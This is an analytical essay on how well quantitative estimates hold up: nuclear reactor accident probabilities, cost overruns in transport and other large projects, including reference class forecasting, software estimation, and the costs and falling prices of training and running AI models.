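A worldwide average of 1 in 100,000 over the whole period is very hard to believe. An average of 1 in 10,000, the international guideline for existing plants, is still possible if Fukushima counts as one accident.

Rates based on actual accidents also depend on judgement. Siu and colleagues list several such rates that appeared after Fukushima, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500. One analyst counted 11 accidents, some at early experimental reactors, and another counted three. The highest rate covers only boiling-water reactors with containment buildings like those at Fukushima, and choosing a group because it has just had an accident is bound to produce a high figure.

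### Are reactors too different to compare?

Siu and colleagues object that all such rates treat reactors as "exchangeable", as though they had the same design and ran under the same conditions. Designs, sites and regulations differ, and owners have made many improvements in response to accidents and to the models themselves. Siu and colleagues also defend the models as a way to find weak points, but they think whether this is more important than the numbers depends on the decision being made.

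They are right about individual plants, since we can learn very little about the risk at a modern American reactor from the Chernobyl accident. But differences between plants can't explain why a whole fleet has more accidents than its models imply. The expected number of accidents is the sum of the individual rates, whether or not these are equal. If 50 reactors each have an annual rate of 1 in 10,000 and another 50 each have a rate of 1 in 100,000, we should expect 0.0055 accidents a year, which we can compare with the actual number.

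A fair comparison would use the estimate that applied to each plant in each year, because today's American models don't describe Soviet reactors in the 1980s. The American accident record doesn't clearly conflict with the American estimates. American reactors have had one core damage accident in about 3,840 reactor-years. Models from the mid-1990s gave an average rate of about 1 per 10,000 reactor-years, which implies 0.38 accidents over that period and a 32% chance of at least one.

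Wheatley and colleagues used near misses to check whether American plants have become safer. For each near miss, analysts estimate the chance that it would have ended in core damage, and then add up these chances. For example, ten near misses with a 1% chance and 100 with a 0.1% chance count as 0.2 accidents, which over 2,000 reactor-years is a rate of 1 in 10,000 per year for each reactor. By this measure, the US rate fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island and is now below 1 in 10,000, close to the calculated figures.

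This supports the NRC's reply, but the check is not fully independent, because the chances assigned to the near misses come from the same kind of model. One of the paper's authors also works at the Leibstadt plant. A companion paper, *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018), reports that the models failed to capture 30% of the significant near misses in the United States between 2000 and 2010.

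The argument about weak points is stronger, because an engineer can compare two versions of a plant without knowing the absolute risk. Suppose a model estimates a core damage frequency of 4 in 100,000 a year, and a new pump would reduce it to 2 in 100,000. Even if both estimates are too low by a factor of five, the pump still halves the risk.

The comparison fails if the model leaves something out. Suppose it omits a flood risk of 10 in 100,000 that the pump does not reduce. The pump then reduces the true risk from 14 to 12 in 100,000, or by only 14%, and the owner might have done better to build a sea wall. Real models have had gaps of this kind. Analysts began to study fires in detail only after one broke out at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975. They paid more attention to shutdown and low-power operation after a French study found that core damage could be about as likely in those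 states as at full power.

### Separate teams and the same system

Calculated risks can differ by a factor of 100 from plant to plant, partly because some plants are safer and partly because analysts use different methods. A benchmark exercise isolates the effect of the methods by having separate teams analyse the same system.

van Oudenaren, Grupa and colleagues (2024), in *A Benchmark Comparison of Level 3 Probabilistic Safety Assessment Codes*, report early results from an exercise on what happens after a radioactive release. Six institutes from different countries received the same description of a leak from a 20-metre stack on flat ground, along with the same 12 sets of weather conditions, and calculated how much radioactivity people downwind would meet. The organisers had refined the description over several rounds so that nobody would misread it.

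The teams' highest result for the concentration in the air was on average 5.4 times the lowest, and ranged from 1.6 to 16 times depending on the weather and the distance. In unstable, dry weather, the teams agreed closely on the dose from inhaling radioactive material, but their results for the dose from material on the ground differed by more than a factor of ten in places.

We can work out a minimum error from such a spread without knowing the right answer. If two results differ by a factor of 16, at least one must be wrong by a factor of four or more, because even if the true value is halfway between them on a logarithmic scale, each is off by a factor of four. The actual errors could be much larger, since all six teams could be wrong in the same direction.

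The exercise did not test how well the teams could estimate the chance of an accident. Hirsch, Einfalt and colleagues (1989) claim in *IAEA Safety Targets and Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that different teams analysing failures with a shared cause in the same system can reach results several orders of magnitude apart. They wrote the report for Greenpeace, which opposes nuclear power, but the generator example shows how easily such differences could arise.

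The NRC's own experts also accept that the uncertainty is large. In several major studies from the 1980s, the top of the 90% interval for core damage frequency was roughly ten times the bottom, or more. Siu and colleagues note that such ranges usually cover uncertainty about the numbers that go into a model but not about the model itself. They advise readers to remember this when results have several significant digits.

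### How much experience a small rate needs

If the chance of an accident is p in each reactor-year, the chance of none in n reactor-years is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we set this equal to 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of (1 − p) is about −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper bound after n reactor-years without an accident. It gives the amount of experience we need to show that a rate is no higher than a certain value:

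| Rate | Accident-free reactor-years needed | Time needed with 400 reactors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 7.5 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 75 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 750 years |

Showing that the accident rate is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year requires 30,000 reactor-years of operation if there are no accidents, and about 47,000 if there is one. Plants also change over such long periods, so by the time enough evidence has been collected, much of it describes equipment that nobody uses any more.

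American reactors have operated for 3,840 reactor-years without a large release of radioactive material before people nearby could take protective action. This shows only that the rate of such releases is probably below about 1 in 1,300 per reactor-year. The models give an average of about 1 in 250,000, nearly 200 times lower, and the record is too short to test that estimate.

According to Plous, NASA once estimated the risk of losing a space shuttle at 1 in 100,000 launches. *Challenger* exploded in 1986 on the shuttle programme's 25th mission. The 24 successful flights before it could rule out only risks above about 12% per launch. By the time the programme ended in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 68. At that rate, the chance of 24 successful flights in a row is 70%.

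## Project cost estimates compared with final costs

Reactor accidents are too rare to test the models that predict them, but builders finish many large projects every year, and each has a final bill to compare with its estimate. In 2002 the planning researchers Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl made this comparison for 258 transport projects in 20 countries. They measured

cost overrun = (final cost − estimated cost) / estimated cost

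The estimate is the budget at the time of the formal decision to build. The estimate and the final cost are in the same year's prices, so inflation does not count as an overrun. A tunnel with a budget of $200 million and a final cost of $260 million has an overrun of 30%.

| Type of project | Projects | Mean overrun | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 58 | 44.7% | 38.4 points |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33 | 33.8% | 62.4 points |
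| Roads | 167 | 20.4% | 29.9 points |

In *Survival of the Un-fittest*, Flyvbjerg (2013) adds that about nine in ten of the projects went over budget, and that estimates did not improve over the 70 years the data cover. Estimators had better data and methods by the end of that period, so Flyvbjerg thinks poor technique can't be the main problem. However, estimators may have improved while the projects got harder at the same rate.

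The owner of the Channel Tunnel between Britain and France told investors that 10% was a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs, but construction went 80% over budget. A small allowance can help sell a project because clients tend to see narrow estimates as a sign of competence.

In *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021) use a later collection of 2,062 public projects from 104 countries, including dams, power plants and buildings. Mean cost overruns were 24% for roads, 40% for rail and 85% for dams, and again they found no improvement over time. New railways also carried an average of 34% fewer passengers than forecast. If planners expect a railway's benefits to be 1.5 times its cost, average errors in both forecasts would reduce that ratio to about 0.7.

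### Bias and scatter

An average overrun of 40% tells us about the bias in a set of estimates but not about the scatter, which is how much individual projects differ from the average. Suppose ten projects each have an estimate of $100 million, and their final costs in millions of dollars are

85, 95, 100, 105, 110, 115, 125, 140, 175 and 350

The mean is $140 million, so a government might add 40% to every budget. Alternatively, it might add only 12.5%, to bring each budget up to the median. The table compares the results, in millions of dollars.

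| Budget for each project | Shortfall over all ten | Average miss | Root-mean-square error | Projects over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (the original estimate) | 400 | 44 | 84 | 7 |
| 112.5 (the median) | 275 | 41 | 79 | 5 |
| 140 (the mean) | 0 | 49 | 74 | 2 |

Adding 40% to each budget removes the bias, so a finance ministry that pays for all ten projects has exactly enough money. But it barely improves the accuracy of individual budgets. The root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses, falls by only 12%, and the average miss grows because seven of the ten projects now have more money than they need.

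The mean also depends heavily on the most expensive project, which cost $350 million. The other nine cost about $117 million on average. If the most expensive project had cost $700 million, the mean of all ten would be $175 million, but the median would still be $112.5 million.

Real overruns are at least this uneven. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. One measure of this is kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution. Flyvbjerg and Bester found a kurtosis of 724 for cost overruns. For a value that high, at least one project must lie about 27 standard deviations from the mean and account for more than a third of the total variance.

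A mean from a small sample is unreliable. If one project in 50 is a disaster, a sample of 20 has a 67% chance of containing none, and its mean will be too low. If the sample does contain one, its mean will probably be too high.

IT projects show how far the mean cost overrun can be from the typical one. *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020), a report for the British government by the consultancy Oxford Global Projects, includes data on 5,303 IT projects. The median overrun was zero, but the mean was 42%, even after the analysts left out the most extreme 5% of projects at each end. Adding 42% to the budget would be far too much for a typical IT project, but too little for the one in five that overran by more than 50%.

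### The dispute over baselines, samples and causes

In 2018 the construction researchers Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui attacked the transport research, calling its findings "myths" and "fake news". Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) replied at length and in similarly harsh terms in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*. The two sides had substantive disagreements about what to measure, which projects to include and why overruns happen.

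Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui wanted to measure overruns from the budget at contract signing, which is set later and is usually higher than the budget at the decision to build. Suppose a city approves a tram line at $100 million, signs contracts for $130 million and pays $143 million. The final cost is 43% over the approved budget and 10% over the contract budget. Flyvbjerg and colleagues answer that the contract budget is the right baseline for judging builders, but that judging how well informed the city was requires the budget it had when it decided to build. Their answer seems right, and it means that two studies can correctly report very different overruns for the same projects.

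Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui objected that the 258 projects do not represent transport projects in general. Flyvbjerg and colleagues had said so themselves in 2002. They think the true overruns are larger, because managers of badly run projects are less likely to release their figures. But researchers and auditors might also look harder at notorious projects, which would bias the sample toward larger overruns. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also reply that the sample must be big enough because the results are statistically significant. This doesn't answer the objection, because significance means only that an average overrun is unlikely to be a fluke of sampling, and the projects with available data could still differ from the others.

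Other data give some support to both sides:

- An earlier study by Love himself found overruns in 55 of 58 Australian transport projects, even measured from the contract.
- The Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, collected data on 51 projects and found overruns in 65% of them, with an average of 52%.
- In a consultancy's database of 542 projects, the same institute found overruns in only 34%, with an average of 24%. It had removed 56 projects with very large overruns, which would have raised both figures.
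- In the newer data from Oxford Global Projects, whose database includes Flyvbjerg's, about seven in ten rail projects and eight in ten road projects overran.

So most large transport projects probably do go over budget, but "nine out of ten" may be too high as a general rule.

The hardest disagreement is about what causes overruns. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui blame complexity, honest error and changes in a project's scope. Flyvbjerg and colleagues agree that scope changes raise costs, but argue that planners underestimate these changes in project after project because of a mixture of optimism and deception. They reason that honest errors would make estimates too high about as often as too low, whereas actual estimates are mostly too low.

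That argument is incomplete, because honest errors can also produce a one-sided record. Suppose a government can build one of two railways, each of which would really cost $100 million. The engineers' estimate for each is equally likely to be $80 million or $120 million, and the government picks the railway with the lower estimate. Three times out of four, that estimate is $80 million and the railway costs 25% more than estimated. The average overrun is about 15%, even though nobody was optimistic or dishonest. Flyvbjerg and Bester accept that this kind of selection probably affects any collection of completed projects.

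There is also direct evidence of deception. One American forecaster told the planning scholar Martin Wachs in an interview that he had repeatedly lowered cost figures and raised passenger figures to please a local politician who wanted a federal grant. Such interviews can't establish what share of the average overrun deception explains.

Chantal Cantarelli, who co-wrote the 2018 reply, later reviewed this literature with Jeffrey Pinto, who has defended the opposite view with Love. In *Reference class forecasting*, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025) consider the question far from settled. Most of the studies they reviewed found optimism a plausible cause, but some found no sign of it and others found pessimism. They also point out that the laboratory research on optimism studied individuals, while teams usually prepare the estimates for large projects.

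### Reference class forecasting

A planner can correct a bias without knowing its cause. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky suggested in 1979 that people should pay less attention to the details of their own plan, which they called the inside view, and more to what happened in similar cases, the outside view. Flyvbjerg turned this into a procedure for budgets, which the British government made mandatory for large transport projects in 2003. For a new railway with a base estimate of $1 billion, it works like this:

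1. Choose a reference class of completed projects, such as the 355 railways in the data from Oxford Global Projects.
2. List their overruns in order of size. Half of the railways overran by 19% or less, and 80% of them by 60% or less.
3. Decide how much risk of an overrun is acceptable.
4. Add the matching percentage to the estimate. A budget of $1.19 billion has an even chance of being enough, and a budget of $1.6 billion has an 80% chance.

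The procedure replaces a single cost estimate with a distribution. Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend budgeting at the mean only for someone who pays for many projects, since savings on some will offset overruns on others. An owner with one large project usually wants at least 80% certainty of staying within budget.

The recommended budget depends on which past projects make up the reference class. A British bridge with a base estimate of $1 billion would need $1.62 billion for 80% certainty if the class is all 117 bridges and tunnels in the worldwide data, or $2.07 billion if it is only the six British ones. The British projects are more similar to the new bridge, but six are too few to estimate an 80th percentile reliably, so Oxford Global Projects recommends the worldwide class. No true reference class exists for a fusion power plant, and AI spending plans raise a similar problem when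 they involve data centres larger than any yet completed.

### Has it made estimates more accurate?

*Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) provides the most direct test by comparing British projects before and after the 2003 rule. The average overrun fell from 38% to 5%. Of the 39 projects approved under the rule, 62% stayed within budget, against a target of 50%. In the United States, where agencies used a different method and aimed for 70%, 53% of 68 projects stayed within budget.

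The fall from 38% to 5% does not necessarily mean that the underlying estimates improved. Adding 31% to every budget would have produced the same fall without any improvement, since 1.38 / 1.31 is about 1.05. The two figures also come from different studies, the first of 50 large public projects of various kinds and the second of 39 transport projects. The later data also exclude cost increases that occurred before the designs were complete.

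Overruns still varied widely after the rule took effect, with a standard deviation of about 40 percentage points and a range from −58% to 176%. The American standard deviation was 27 points. The root-mean-square error, which combines bias and scatter, was about 40% for the British budgets and about 28% for the American ones. The single British project with the 176% overrun accounts for about half of the British variance, so this difference doesn't prove that the American method is better. A uniform uplift can correct the average overrun, and the British rule seems to have done so while leaving the cost of each individual project nearly as uncertain as before.

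Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 articles on the method, and most of the tests they describe favour it. Many of these tests apply the method to finished projects to see how well it would have predicted their costs. They can't show how planners behave when they know their figures will be adjusted. A planner who expects an automatic uplift of 40% can cancel it by lowering the base estimate by 29%. Contractors and managers may also find ways to spend a larger budget because it is available.

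Some tests went badly or gave mixed results:

- A long case study of a Danish public megaproject found that the method did not improve the cost estimates. The people who applied it had interests of their own.
- Iceland's road administration had little to gain from it, because its existing estimates were already fairly accurate.
- For the decommissioning of nine American nuclear plants, traditional methods did better at moderate levels of certainty, and reference classes did better at high ones.
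- Among 57 hydropower dams with World Bank funding, the method would have stopped some that lost money. It would also have stopped some worthwhile ones, and the dams as a group would have performed no better economically.

The Edinburgh tram was another apparent failure, since its final cost exceeded a budget that was supposed to have an 80% chance of being enough. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that one in five such budgets should be too low, and that the planners later went back to conventional estimating. We can't learn much from one outcome about whether the 80% was right.

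In their reply to Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, Flyvbjerg and colleagues claim that more detailed estimates can't on average be more accurate than forecasts from a reference class. The evidence in the review does not support such a strong claim. In a study of 420 public buildings in Turkey, reference classes gave the most accurate forecasts before design, but statistical models that used the detailed estimates were more accurate after it. Another researcher combined a reference class with a model of the specific project, and in simulations the combination had a smaller error than either alone.

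### Estimates at different stages of design

Engineers have long assumed that estimates become more accurate as a design develops. AACE International, an association of cost engineers, divides estimates for industrial process plants into five classes by how fully the project has been defined. The table gives the widest ranges AACE expects for three of the classes.

| Class | Share of definition complete | Final cost compared with estimate |
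|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0–2% | 50% below to 100% above |
| 3 | 10–40% | 20% below to 30% above |
| 1 | 65–100% | 10% below to 15% above |

These ranges are guidelines based on professional experience, not a record of how estimates turned out. For a $100 million plant, the range narrows from $50–200 million at the start to $90–115 million when the design is nearly complete.

In 1981, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* by Edward Merrow, Kenneth Phillips and Christopher Myers. They compared 106 cost estimates for 44 plants with actual costs. Many of the plants used technology that was new at commercial scale. Costs grew most when the project was poorly defined at the time of the estimate and when much of the plant relied on unproven technology. These two factors and a few others, such as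 the number of linked process steps, explained 83% of the variation in cost growth.

In their equation, each additional ten percentage points of plant cost in unproven technology lowers the ratio of estimated to final cost by about 0.03. If the estimate for a conventional plant were 90% of its final cost (an overrun of 11%), the estimate for an otherwise similar plant with half its cost in unproven technology would be 75% of its final cost (an overrun of 33%). A uniform uplift would raise both estimates by the same percentage. The 83% probably overstates how well the equation would predict a new plant, because the researchers fitted it to the same plants. Still, it is much better evidence than the transport averages that someone can tell a risky estimate from a safe one in advance.

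The British transport data are less encouraging. Oxford Global Projects compared estimates from three stages of approval: an early outline, a later outline, and the full business case just before the decision to build.

| Type of project | Median overrun at every stage | 80th percentile, early outline | 80th percentile, later outline | 80th percentile, full business case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 19% | 121% | 77% | 60% |
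| Roads | 16% | 108% | 64% | 47% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 20% | 123% | 79% | 62% |
| Buildings | 13% | 145% | 101% | 84% |
| IT | 0% | 111% | 60% | 50% |

Planning made very large overruns less likely but did not change the typical overrun, which surprised the analysts. They suggest that planners become attached to their first estimate and adjust it only slightly. Most projects never have a major change of scope, so firmer plans improve only the upper end of the distribution of overruns.

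We should be cautious about the separate rows, though. For rail, roads, bridges and tunnels, and buildings, the 80th percentile falls by exactly 44 points and then by exactly 17. Four independent data sets would be unlikely to match this closely, so the analysts probably estimated the change between stages once and applied it to all four types.

### Analysis or decisions?

Cost estimates narrow as a design develops, partly because it contains more analysis and partly because it contains more decisions. Suppose a town wants a new library but has not chosen its size. At $5,000 per square metre, a building of between 4,000 and 12,000 square metres would cost $20–60 million. When the council settles on 6,000 square metres, the estimate becomes $30 million and most of the range disappears, although nobody has learned anything about construction costs. If the council later changes the size, the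 cost will fall outside the narrower range.

Study can reduce other uncertainties. Engineers can drill into the ground under the library to find out whether it needs deep foundations, or build a small pilot plant for a new chemical process. Both cost money and take time, but unlike further work on the same spreadsheet, they provide new facts.

The AACE classes and the RAND study can't separate the effect of more investigation from the effect of more decisions, because a well-defined project has usually had both. A study of 369 Turkish public buildings, included in the review by Cantarelli and colleagues, comes closer. Some estimates used only the floor area and a standard cost per square metre, while others priced the items of work in detail. The detailed estimates were no more accurate, even though they used much more information about each project.

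A better test would give several teams the same fixed design and randomly assign them to spend, say, ten or 100 hours on the estimate. If the final design stayed the same, any difference in accuracy would come from the analysis. Until someone runs such a test, it seems likely that much of the narrowing comes from owners deciding what they want, and most of the rest from site surveys and pilot plants.

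### Software and the cone of uncertainty

Software developers have their own version of the estimate classes. In 1981 the engineer Barry Boehm published a chart in which a project's possible cost at the start ranges from a quarter of the estimate to four times the estimate, and the range narrows steadily as the developers settle the requirements and design. The chart later became known as the cone of uncertainty, and many textbooks use it to argue against firm promises early in a project.

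Boehm based his original ranges on his own judgement. He and his students later compared the cone with data from US Air Force projects and other sources, and its supporters also cite work at NASA. The IT figures from Oxford Global Projects partly fit the cone, since the 80th percentile overrun fell from 111% at the early outline to 50% at the full business case. But the median overrun was zero throughout, so a manager with a typical project had little to gain from waiting for a later estimate.

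Todd Little, a software manager, challenged the cone of uncertainty in 2006 with records from his employer, Landmark Graphics. He compared estimates of the time remaining with the time that projects actually took from that point. The relative uncertainty of the estimates stayed nearly the same throughout a project.

The cone and Little's finding may both be right, because the cone concerns the estimate for the whole project, while Little's finding concerns the work that remains. Suppose developers expect a project to take 12 months and can predict the remaining time only to within a factor of two. At the start, the total could be anywhere from 6 to 24 months. After nine months they expect three more, which could turn out to be anywhere from 1.5 to 6, so the total is now between 10.5 and 15 months. The range for the total has shrunk from 18 months to 4.5 because most of the work is finished,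 even though the developers are no better at predicting the rest.

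## Estimates of what AI costs

The cost of developing an AI model, unlike the final cost of a railway, rarely becomes public. Outsiders have to estimate it from the amount of computing used, and even careful ones can get very different answers because they count different things.

### Chips, hours and prices

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) explains how Epoch AI estimates training costs. The analyst first works out the number of chip-hours. If the developer has published the number of chips and the length of the training run, the analyst multiplies them. Otherwise, the analyst can estimate how many arithmetic operations the training needed and divide by the speed each chip reaches in practice.

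The next step is a price for each chip-hour. The simplest choice is what cloud companies charge to rent the chip. For a developer that owns its chips, Cottier and colleagues instead count the value the hardware loses during training. They assume that it loses about 28% of its value each year as better chips come out, which gives

hardware cost ≈ value at the start × (hours of training / 8,760) × 0.32

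where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is the same yearly loss expressed as a continuous rate. If a company buys 10,000 chips with their servers and network for $400 million and trains a model on them for 100 days, the hardware cost is about $35 million. Energy adds much less. If each chip and its share of the cooling use one kilowatt, at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs $1.9 million.

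Staff costs are harder to estimate. OpenAI listed 284 contributors to GPT-4, but outsiders can't tell how much time each spent on it. Cottier and colleagues used a 90% interval of 5% to 80% of a full-time job for each person, and $210,000 to $690,000 for a year's pay. The high end is 16 times the low end for working time but only about three times for pay, so better salary data would do little to narrow the estimate.

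Cost estimates based on rental prices were, on average, about twice as high as those based on lost value. Cottier and colleagues trust the lower figures more because large developers usually own their chips or negotiate private deals. But both methods gave almost the same growth rate. From 2016, the cost of the largest training runs rose 2.4-fold a year by one method, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9, and 2.5-fold by the other. An error that doubles every cost doesn't change the growth rate, so outsiders can know the trend better than the cost of any one model.

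### What counts as the cost

Cottier and colleagues estimate that the final training run for GPT-4 cost $40 million in lost hardware value and energy. The hardware cost for the whole development, including experiments and failed attempts, was about $90 million. Buying the chips for the final run would have cost about $800 million. That last figure is the relevant one for whether a new company could afford to train such a model, although most of the money buys hardware that the company can use again.

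The best-known dispute of this kind concerns DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model that reportedly came close to the best American models at a small fraction of their cost. DeepSeek (2024) reported that training took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips. Assuming a rental price of $2 an hour, the company estimated the cost at $5.576 million. It said this excluded earlier research and experiments, which people can easily omit to mention when they quote the figure.

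The four digits in DeepSeek's cost estimate come from its count of chip-hours. The hourly price is a round assumption, and at $1.50 or $2.50 an hour the cost would be $4.2 million or $7.0 million. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses the size of the model and its training data to predict about 2.5 million chip-hours, within about 10% of DeepSeek's figure. Its cost estimate is only $2.9 million, because it assumes a price of little more than $1 an hour. So the number of hours looks plausible, and most of the difference between the two cost estimates comes from the price.

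The choice of which costs to include matters more than either. The table applies Epoch AI's ratios for other models to DeepSeek-V3. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing in total as the final training run alone. The third row adds the cost of research staff, at 29–49% of the total.

| What the figure includes | Cost of DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|
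| Final training run, at $2 per chip-hour | $5.6 million |
| All computing for development | $7–22 million |
| All computing and research staff | $9–44 million |
| Buying the 2,048 chips, at an assumed $30,000 each | $61 million |

The middle rows are rough because the ratios come from models by other companies, with different salaries and practices, but they show how comparing different kinds of cost can mislead. Dividing the $800 million for GPT-4's hardware by DeepSeek's $5.6 million makes DeepSeek-V3 look about 140 times cheaper. If renting chips for GPT-4's final run would have cost twice the $40 million estimate, as it did for the average model, the like-for-like ratio is about 14.

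### Forecasts and changed plans

Cottier and colleagues also extended the trend from GPT-4 to forecast that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. The interval for the growth rate alone gives a range of about $560 million to $2.3 billion.

By the same trend, the most expensive model would have cost about $300 million in July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is $490 million, so the forecast was, if anything, too low at that point. This is a weak test because it compares one Epoch AI estimate with another.

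Total spending on computing has grown faster. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. At the 2.4-fold growth rate for training runs, it would have been less than $7 billion a year by then. But that rate doesn't describe a company's total spending, which presumably also includes running its models for customers.

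Companies' spending plans are a different kind of estimate because the companies can change them. The large technology companies revised their 2026 capital spending plans during the year. Successive reports put OpenAI's planned spending on computing through 2030 at about $600 billion, $750 billion and $856 billion. The last figure is 43% higher than the first, but we can't call the increase a cost overrun without knowing what the extra money would buy.

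Suppose a company plans ten data centres at $10 billion each and later announces twelve at $11 billion each. Its budget has risen by $32 billion, from $100 billion to $132 billion. Of that increase, $20 billion comes from a change of plan, because the company added two data centres at the original price. The other $12 billion comes from a forecasting error, because the company underestimated the price. To make this split for OpenAI, an outsider would need to know how much computing each total covers and check that all three reports counted the same things.

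### How fast does AI get cheaper?

The price of using a model is easier to observe than the cost of making one, because companies publish it. They usually charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. To estimate how fast the price of a given level of ability falls, researchers have to decide how to measure ability and whether to track only the cheapest models or all of them.

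Epoch AI tracked the lowest price per token among models that could match older models' scores on six benchmarks, or standard tests. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracked the cost of running a whole benchmark, which also depends on how many tokens a model uses. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) did something similar with five tests of mathematics, science and games. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) built a price index for all the models on sale and adjusted it for their capability, much as statisticians do for computers.

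| Estimate | What the buyer gets | Period | Fall in price per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Tokens from the cheapest model that matches an older one | To early 2025 | 9-fold to 900-fold |
| Roodman | A given benchmark score | Since 2023 | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A given benchmark score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5-fold to 10-fold |
| Zhu | Tokens, adjusted for capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |
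| Zhu | A completed task | April 2025 to July 2026 | Unclear |

Some of the gap comes from how cost is defined. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens to solve the same share, at about a third of the cost, so the price per token must have nearly tripled. AI therefore became more expensive when measured by token price, even though the cost of getting the same result was falling about fivefold a year.

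The definition can also lower the estimated rate of price decline. Gundlach and colleagues point out that many newer models write out long chains of reasoning, so an answer can be expensive even when each token is cheap. They give this as one reason their rates are lower than Epoch AI's. They also had almost ten times as many models per benchmark and left out the earliest years, when prices may have fallen unusually fast.

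The estimated rate of decline probably depends heavily on the years chosen. According to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, neredeyse tarihteki tüm teknolojilerden daha hızlı ucuzluyor*, a Turkish summary of Roodman's report, the cost of a given score fell by 66% a quarter at first but by only 32% a quarter two years later, or about 75-fold and 5-fold a year. The 13-fold average lies between these rates and is a poor guide to next year's price. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, apply that average to the past five years, but the data start in 2023. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that the earlier part is an extrapolation.

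How fast prices fall also depends on the level of ability. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Over the same period, the cost of running the best models rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year because they were larger and reasoned at greater length, so a customer who always wants the best model may never benefit from the falling prices.

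Analysts can get different rates of price decline from the same data, depending on how they fit a line to it. In Epoch AI's data, the lowest price for matching GPT-4 on the science questions fell from $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 to $0.12 in December 2024. Those two prices alone imply a 26-fold fall each year, while Epoch AI's line through all six prices gives 40-fold. The LessWrong post *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every* has a more extreme example from a programming test. Three standard ways of fitting a line to the same points gave halving times of 2.43, 1.41 and 1.03 months, which are yearly falls of about 31-fold, 360-fold and 3,200-fold. The methods differ in whether they treat the scatter as error in the price, in the date or in both.

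### A price index and its scale

Zhu's rate of decline is much slower than the others, with a central estimate of about 40% a year and a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The average posted price rose slightly, so the whole decline came from new models being more capable than earlier ones. The index fell in steps, when particular models went on sale, and did not fall at all between January and July 2026.

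Zhu's index follows the whole market, including expensive models that few people should choose, but this explains at most part of its slower fall. Zhu also tracked the cheapest model above each of two fixed levels of capability, and those prices fell by only 37% and 57% a year, still much more slowly than the 5-fold to 10-fold falls that Gundlach and colleagues found. The remaining gap probably comes from differences in the years studied and the levels of capability held fixed.

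Zhu's result also depends heavily on the capability scale. Six of the benchmarks used for the scale showed signs that models had seen the questions during training. Excluding them hardly changed the ranking of the models (the correlation was 0.998), but it reduced the estimated price decline from about 40% to 29% a year, with an interval that included zero. The estimate can change when the ranking barely does because a price index depends on how much better one model is than another, not just their order.

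An earlier version of the paper estimated a fall of about 52% a year. Zhu lowered the estimate after noticing that the final month's prices came from a different source and that the change of source looked like a price cut. Using a large panel of 21,024 prices did not prevent this error.

Zhu gives three estimates of how fast the price of a completed task changed, all ending in July 2026. The price rose 36% a year measured from April 2025, rose 120% a year from September 2025, and fell 38% a year from March 2026. These estimates don't establish that the price rose and then fell, because they use different statistical windows and all three intervals include the possibility of no change. Zhu also had only one measurement of how many tokens each model uses, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to all the earlier months. Zhu's new version withdraws the earlier version's result on tasks.

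### Algorithmic efficiency

AI prices can fall because chips improve, companies compete harder or better algorithms need less computing. Gundlach and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of better algorithms. They looked only at open-weight models because anyone can download and run them, which limits how much profit sellers can add. They then divided the fall in price by the fall in hardware costs, which left a fall of about 3-fold a year.

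*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates that the computing needed for a given task falls 3.22-fold each year, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75. The uncertainty grows as these reductions compound. After three years, the task would need about 1/33 of the original computing under the central estimate, but the interval runs from about 1/4 to 1/300.

Others get much higher rates. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, another LessWrong post, estimates how quickly developers reduce the computing needed to train a model as good as an existing one. Its method gives reductions of 16-fold to 60-fold a year, though the author's best guess is 20-fold. One reader objected that the detailed results showed the method was unreliable. The author agreed that nobody should be confident in the particular number.

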